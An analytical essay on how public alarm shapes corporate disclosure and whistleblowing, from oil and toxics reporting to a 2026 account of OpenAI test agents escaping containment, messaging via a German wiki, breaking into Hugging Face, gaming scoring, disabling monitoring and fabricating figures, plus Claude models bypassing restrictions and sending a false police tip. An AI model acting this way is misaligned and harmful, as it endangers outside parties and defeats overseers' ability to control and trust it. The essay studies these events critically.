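In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In his 1992 article *Intra-Industry Environmental Disclosures in Response to the Alaskan Oil Spill*, the accounting researcher Dennis Patten compared how much space oil companies other than Exxon devoted to the environment in their annual reports before and after the spill. They devoted significantly more afterward, and the increase was greater among larger companies and among the part-owners of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline.

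Public alarm can evidently make companies write more about a risk even when they did not cause the accident. But Patten measured the length of disclosures, and companies chose what to include, so a page about a company's bird sanctuary would count as much as a page about the condition of its tankers.

### Pollution figures that companies had to publish

After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The EPA released the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. They lost less if investors already knew something about their pollution, for example because the government had linked them to hazardous waste sites. Investors therefore seem to have learned something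 from the figures that the companies could have published earlier but had not.

Some companies responded by polluting less, or at least reporting less pollution. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

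Part of this decline probably occurred only in the reports. The law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reported figures also followed an unnatural pattern, which can be a sign that people guessed the numbers or made them up.

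Another problem is that factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases fall to zero, although it may be releasing almost as much as before. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such effects could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

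The inventory was still far more informative than the oil companies' annual reports because every factory had to answer the same questions, although hardly anyone checked the answers.

### Two confidential systems

Some industries get people to report dangers by promising not to publish everything. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

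The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a description. NASA's analysts can call with questions before they remove the details that identify the person. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

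NASA has received more than two million reports and publishes many of them without names, so the public can learn about a danger without learning who made the mistake. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report one.

The nuclear industry discloses much less. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but utility heads hear how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that competitors accept this because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, which gave each utility a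 strong interest in how the worst-run plant was managed.

Rees also describes a case in which INPO's private criticism became much more effective after a public regulator acted. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the federal regulator, the NRC, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's leaders a blunt message blaming its management, and the top executives left in 1988.

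People who live near a nuclear plant can't read the findings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold INPO reports from a public interest group, partly so that the industry would keep supplying them. Residents therefore depend on the NRC to act on the reports.

### Meta after the Haugen leak

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta). According to a 2019 company slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

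The company replied that the figure applied only to girls who already said they had such issues. If 30 girls in 100 said so, for example, Instagram made the issues worse for about 10. Meta's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, added that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The company then published two of its internal slide presentations, with notes that criticized some of its researchers' wording. It also paused work on a version of Instagram for children.

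The correction about the one-in-three figure was fair, and readers of the first headlines needed it. But the company had known about the research for two years and published it only after a journalist had obtained it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world would teach them that it was safer not to do such research. This resembles Polinsky and Shavell's point that a duty to publish can discourage testing. Some later evidence suggests that something similar happened at Meta. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about research on children in virtual reality. The employees alleged that after the leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed such studies. Meta said the examples had been stitched together to fit a false narrative, and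 that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including the safety of young people.

Both accounts could be true, because the number of approved studies doesn't show which questions the lawyers kept out. A list of all the proposed studies, including the rejected ones, would be better evidence. Public information suggests that the leak increased disclosure for a few weeks and may have limited for years what the company was willing to find out.

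### Who revealed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The company intended the AI agents to work alone in an isolated environment, but without any human telling them to, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Even without a legal requirement, a firm can be forced to disclose a problem if someone else has already revealed it or soon will.

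| Date in 2026 | What became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Voluntary, by Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's | Forced by Hugging Face's disclosure |
| July 28 | The agents had also used accounts on four other services | Voluntary, after demands for details |
| August 5 | Agents had been getting around restrictions since May | Voluntary, after demands for details |
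| August 26 | OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and outsiders had studied the agents' reasoning | Voluntary, after demands for details |
| September 4 | Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| September 16 | There had been six more incidents | Voluntary, after the German case |
| November 16 | OpenAI had told California of more than 80 cases | Private report that the state made public |

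Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent. The company had reported the break-in to the police but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 19 a security alert inside OpenAI started an investigation, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to OpenAI's later technical report, when OpenAI called, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21.

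One day from discovery to announcement is fast. But Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably couldn't have stayed silent for long.

The announcement left a lot out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the whole industry to reveal more about how companies use AI internally. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. A week later it added that the agents had used exposed credentials on other services. *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (The Hacker News, 2026) pointed out that this made the incident wider than people had thought.

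Some of the pressure came from testers outside OpenAI. According to an August 10 letter from Rep. Casar's office, the British government's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice taken unapproved actions involving real accounts and services. On August 5 OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used the talk to trace the agents' behavior back to early May.

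### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's full report of August 26 included embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test that later led to the break-in, and decided they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, one day before the relevant agents got back onto the internet.

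In a summary for the public, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and conceded that the leaders who handled the July outage had not known about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The July 21 announcement had mentioned only that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally, which was true but could easily have led readers to conclude that the company's monitoring had worked.

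Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face published in July.

### An investigation on the company's terms

On the same day, two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own 91-page account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

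OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said publicly in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead, from the agents' recorded reasoning, that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents that attack other firms to deceive a scoring program are a harder problem than agents that steal answers, which a company could address by hiding the answers better.

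OpenAI gave the three researchers over a thousand unedited transcripts, and they took no payment. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six. Wijk and colleagues called the arrangement an excellent precedent. They were also open about its limits:

- **Period.** They mostly studied July 7 to 13, so they did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
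- **Subject.** They examined how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to prevent another.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The researchers stated that, apart from removals they had marked, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate, which can refuse them access next time. The most serious limit is on the investigation's subject, because the investigators could report embarrassing findings about OpenAI's models but were not asked to judge its managers. Most of what OpenAI disclosed about the missed alerts is supported only by the company's own account.

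Members of Congress wanted the full traces, the complete records of what the agents did and wrote. The chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had already asked for a briefing, according to *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, then announced a letter in which 28 members of Congress asked for more information and noted that OpenAI had not released the logs. OpenAI answered on August 31 by pointing to its talk and the published reports. Casar called the answer "insufficient" in a reply his office published.

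OpenAI had a good reason not to publish complete logs, which would contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the logs from investigators who agree to keep them confidential.

### The German wiki

Two days after Casar's reply, a Reuters story revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Starting in May, its agents had used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German website for programmers, as a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid monitoring. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When the site's moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups.

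People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. It explained its silence in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. It said it had considered the wiki an example of misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend), similar to examples it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

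The missing standard is a real problem. OpenAI had described agents misusing the internet in earlier publications, but those descriptions did not help the people who ran this website. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the July break-in and that the company had refused to answer. By then OpenAI could no longer reasonably assume that another case would be of no interest.

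On September 9, the date of two letters from senators, Nolan (2026) reported further discoveries in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and an explanation of the limits on METR and Redwood. The letter cited an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle. He demanded answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

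### A framework for reporting, and a lawsuit

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six more incidents. In one, a model looked for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures a user wanted, it made them up. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it had several cases to publish together.

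Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident and ask the company to publish it, and senior safety staff decide what to investigate. This should make some cases public sooner, including cases that OpenAI hasn't yet fixed. But the company still chooses what to publish, and outsiders can't see what it rejects. OpenAI said the six incidents came from the previous six months, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, eleven months before publication.

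California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He calls the break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit made public that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from all the major developers. The two counts use different definitions, and many of OpenAI's incidents may have been minor. Still, the gap fits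 the prediction that authorities hear more bad news in private than the public does. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, so the company probably did not volunteer the number.

The suit also shows how a company's disclosures can be used against it, which other companies' lawyers will have noticed. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and its own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. At the same time, he accused the company of lacking transparency. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

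### Anthropic's report and the police complaint

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. On September 2, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) judged both Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers to Congress inadequate.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

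In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as *Fortune* reported that month.

Their complaint combines slow detection and slow disclosure, which have different solutions. If Anthropic needed most of the two months to notice what its model had done, it needs better monitoring. A reporting deadline would have helped only if Anthropic noticed quickly and then waited. OpenAI had both problems. It took about a week to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, though it then announced it within a day, and it knew about the German wiki for weeks without telling the public.

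Anthropic's report was voluntary, though it came after two months of letters from Congress and news about a competitor. The public learned of the incidents from Anthropic itself, and in that respect the report went further than OpenAI had with the wiki.

### What the law required

California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, but it may not have covered these events. It mostly requires reports only after harm such as an injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Its exception for models that deceive their developer might apply, since the agents tried to falsify records of their actions. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a human, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't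 cover these events.

As of early December 2026, the public can't tell whether companies have reported any incidents to California under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Nobody outside the government can yet judge whether the reporting system is working.

On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. The European code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki fits neither category well, so OpenAI may have reported it out of caution. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, European officials knew about the incident while Americans who had asked about such cases did not.

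A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the important risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something material. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing in the fall of 2026, so this duty applies to its offering documents. The threat of lawsuits gives companies more reason to be truthful in these documents than in a blog post. But companies write them for investors and usually describe what might go wrong in general terms. A warning that models may behave in unexpected ways could satisfy an investor's lawyer without giving a public agency, such as the Philadelphia police, any useful information.

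Broader measures of openness haven't risen steadily either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their data, computing power, risks and users. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers began asking companies directly for information, and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

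The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies in 2025, so part of the fall in scores doesn't reflect any change in the companies' behavior. The 2025 scores also predate the alarm of 2026. They are still evidence against the idea that developers publish more simply because more people are paying attention to AI, since attention grew greatly over those two years.

### Whether alarm changed what companies disclosed

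Disclosure increased after the break-in. Within six weeks, OpenAI went from a short announcement to a 37-page technical report, and it let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. There was also more to disclose, because the agents had become capable of doing more damage. But some of the incidents OpenAI published in September had happened months earlier, so new events can't explain the whole increase.

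Candor improved less consistently. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face disclosed the ignored June alert, which is the best evidence that pressure can produce an honest admission, because the company could probably have left it out without anyone noticing. Nine days later, however, the public learned about the wiki from Reuters. OpenAI said the two events were unrelated and that the wiki did not belong in the report. The report was indeed about Hugging Face, but the company could have published a separate one about the wiki.

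The two cases differ most in timing. OpenAI took less than a day to disclose the break-in at a technology company that had its own investigators and detailed records, but said nothing for weeks about the incident affecting a nearly abandoned website. The break-in was also far more serious, which could explain the faster disclosure, but the comparison suggests that a company discloses sooner when it expects someone else to expose the problem.

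Public alarm may have delayed the news about the wiki. According to Reuters's sources, OpenAI kept the incident quiet while its executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Another admission in August would have done more damage than one in May, when few people were paying attention. The promise of a reporting framework came on September 5, the day after the Reuters story and three days before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the wider panic. Exposure by outsiders therefore explains the framework better than national alarm does.

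## What employees have disclosed and what it cost them

American employees have exposed more corporate fraud than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because some of the journalists credited with another 13% may have had a secret source inside the company.

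Many of these employees suffered for it. About ten of the 27 concealed their names. Of the 17 or so who didn't, 82%, or only 14 people, said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Nearly a third of the named employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up in revenge for being fired.

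In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied a much larger group, up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. This law lets someone who exposes fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. According to their lawsuits, 79% suffered retaliation, and more than a third lost their jobs. Plaintiffs have a reason to overstate how badly they were treated, but the 79% is close to the share Dyck and colleagues found.

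Their later careers went better than these figures suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. But people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile. Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers, using the median income of their neighborhoods. By this rough measure, whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower, even ten years later. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs, and managers lost little.

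The prospect of a reward seems to bring more employees forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, where the government is a major customer and the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who warns about a dangerous model usually has no prospect of such a reward, because the government hasn't lost any money.

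Workers also report more hazards when losing their job would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints, mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, and the regulator found more violations. Higher benefits don't make workplaces more dangerous, so many of these workers had probably already known about the hazards and kept quiet.

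### Whether attention makes people speak

In theory, public attention should bring more employees forward. The best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. OSHA issued press releases about violations only if the fine exceeded a threshold. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses this rule to compare counties where OSHA had publicized a violation with counties in the same state where the fine was too small for a press release. Publicity increased tips from workers in the same industry nearby by about 15%.

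In a preliminary draft of the study, Heese and Leonelli report that tips did not rise significantly unless news organizations covered the press release, and that the effect disappeared after about six months. The increase also came mostly from states with strong unions, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation. Attention can evidently lead employees to speak, though the effect here was small. Part of the increase may have come from workers learning how to complain, since it mostly followed press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program.

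*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested the motives separately in a laboratory experiment with 471 people in California. Each invented firm had a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, which took $1 from each of six people representing the public. Each employee said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

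The researchers varied three things. Some employees would get $5 for reporting. Some knew that members of the public could send a smiling, neutral or frowning face to anyone who reported. In some sessions the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, and in others only the people in the firm knew. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
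|---|---|---|
| No reward, no public judgment | 19% | 23% |
| Public judgment only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Reward and public judgment | 40% | 57% |

Public judgment increased reporting only when the public knew about the harm and the employee received a reward. Without a reward, the public's awareness made no clear difference. When the public didn't know about the harm, judgment tended to reduce reporting, perhaps because employees expected people to see them as snitches.

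This weakly supports the idea that public alarm alone makes insiders speak. But each of the eight groups had only about 25 employees, and Butler and colleagues had not expected the reward to fail in one of them. The participants also risked only a few dollars and a frowning face, while an AI researcher may risk a career and hope to prevent a catastrophe.

In a field experiment at the Afghan Ministry of Education, reported in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin offered some employees money to report absent colleagues. Fiorin concludes that rewards can discourage reporting when people know their reports may get colleagues punished, because they dislike taking money for harming others.

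### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Contracts can keep employees quiet even if they want to speak. In *Employee Non‐Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto studied state laws that weakened agreements to keep misconduct secret. Afterward, news about the affected companies increased, became more negative and caused stronger market reactions. The agreements had apparently suppressed information that investors cared about.

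OpenAI asked departing employees for a broader, lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Such a non-disparagement agreement can forbid even opinions that reveal no secrets. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The news site Vox reported the terms that May, and OpenAI dropped them within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have pressured employees to sign, because they had no way to know that.

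In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish employees who went public after those routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which fits the prediction that current employees will be more reluctant to speak than former ones.

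Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Altman that August about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites the letter in its review of whistleblowing. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill followed a dispute over contracts rather than an accident, and it came more than a year before the alarm of 2026.

### Speaking out in 2026, and three dismissals

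Jacob Coxon forfeited his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. His resignation brought far more attention to the subject, and this time current employees spoke under their own names. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes several of their posts. Two days after the resignation, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, warned about the danger of rushing toward AI that improves itself.

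Others spoke out after leaving. David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in late September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On October 5, Coxon told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

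On October 1, three weeks after the posts, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The *Wall Street Journal* identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Wang. They disputed the company's account in an open letter to its safety committees and board members.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith (reply printed in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

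Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that studied the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

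Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable to the people monitoring them. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by supporters of AI whistleblowers, adds that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

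The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' public criticism for weeks, which gives its account some support. But a company that wanted to get rid of a critic could also look for a rule the critic had broken. To judge, an outsider would need to see the investigation file and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

The same problem arose in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the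 company knew what they had supposedly leaked.

The dismissals of October 2026 may discourage disclosure even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who work with outside evaluators can't tell from the company's statements what they may safely share, so cautious ones will share less. OpenAI had signed the White House accord two days before it announced the dismissals, and the accord's outside auditors will depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions.

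Movchan Agency surveyed AI workers the same month, and 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

The question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, although headlines described the result as silence about safety. An engineer who once said nothing about a chatbot's poor arithmetic would count. The figure also depends heavily on whom the agency considered an AI worker and how it found them. It is poor evidence of how many researchers at leading laboratories are keeping quiet about a serious danger.

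### When the danger breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Suppose that in June 2026 an OpenAI engineer had realized that agents in a security test could reach the internet and attack another company, and had warned a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, think it is unclear whether the law would have covered that engineer. The test was probably legal, and the agents hadn't yet broken into the other company. After the break-in, the engineer could have reported a possible crime, but it would have been too late to prevent it.

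Federal employees have broader protection. They may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley's bill would apply a similar standard to AI companies. In June 2026, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, a few weeks after Coxon's post, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

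Other governments have opened channels for reports. The European Commission's AI Office has run one since November 2025. New York Attorney General Letitia James has invited AI workers to send complaints through a confidential portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | A specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the firm |
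| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| EU reporting channel | People with a professional connection to a provider of AI models | Suspected violations of the AI Act | The AI Office |
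| New York portal | Workers who know about misconduct at AI companies | Unsafe or illegal conduct | The state Attorney General |

SB 53 covers the fewest people. It probably wouldn't protect a researcher in Coxon's former job, which was building models rather than managing their risks. The federal bill would protect that researcher, but only for reporting a specific danger. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 but can't point to a particular model or decision might not qualify.

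The EU channel accepts only reports of legal violations, a limit that resembles the gap American employees complain about. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a violation. A broad duty on companies can therefore let employees report some of the risks that a broad whistleblower law would cover.

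Employees can send information through the European and New York channels, but their protection against retaliation comes from other laws. New York's protection is unusual among the states because it covers more than reports of illegal conduct. EU protection depends on each member country's laws and may be of little use to someone who works in San Francisco.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill names outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. Even if the researchers' account of their dismissals is correct, these protections might not apply to someone fired for telling METR too much.

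Legal protection may also do less than its supporters hope. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress passed after the Enron scandal affected whistleblowing, although their data ended only two years later. Heese and Leonelli's draft cites a study of 677 retaliation complaints in which only 2% of the rulings favored the employee. Some other cases may have settled, but an employee can't count on that. The unemployment study suggests that income during the dispute might encourage more people to speak up than the right to sue does.

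Confidential channels work only if people trust them. In a survey described in the same draft, 59% of respondents believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A leaked training method could intensify the race that many AI whistleblowers warn about, and leaked records of an attack by AI agents could help criminals. OpenAI also argues that its work requires "a high degree of trust". If managers expect leaks, they may share bad results with fewer employees.

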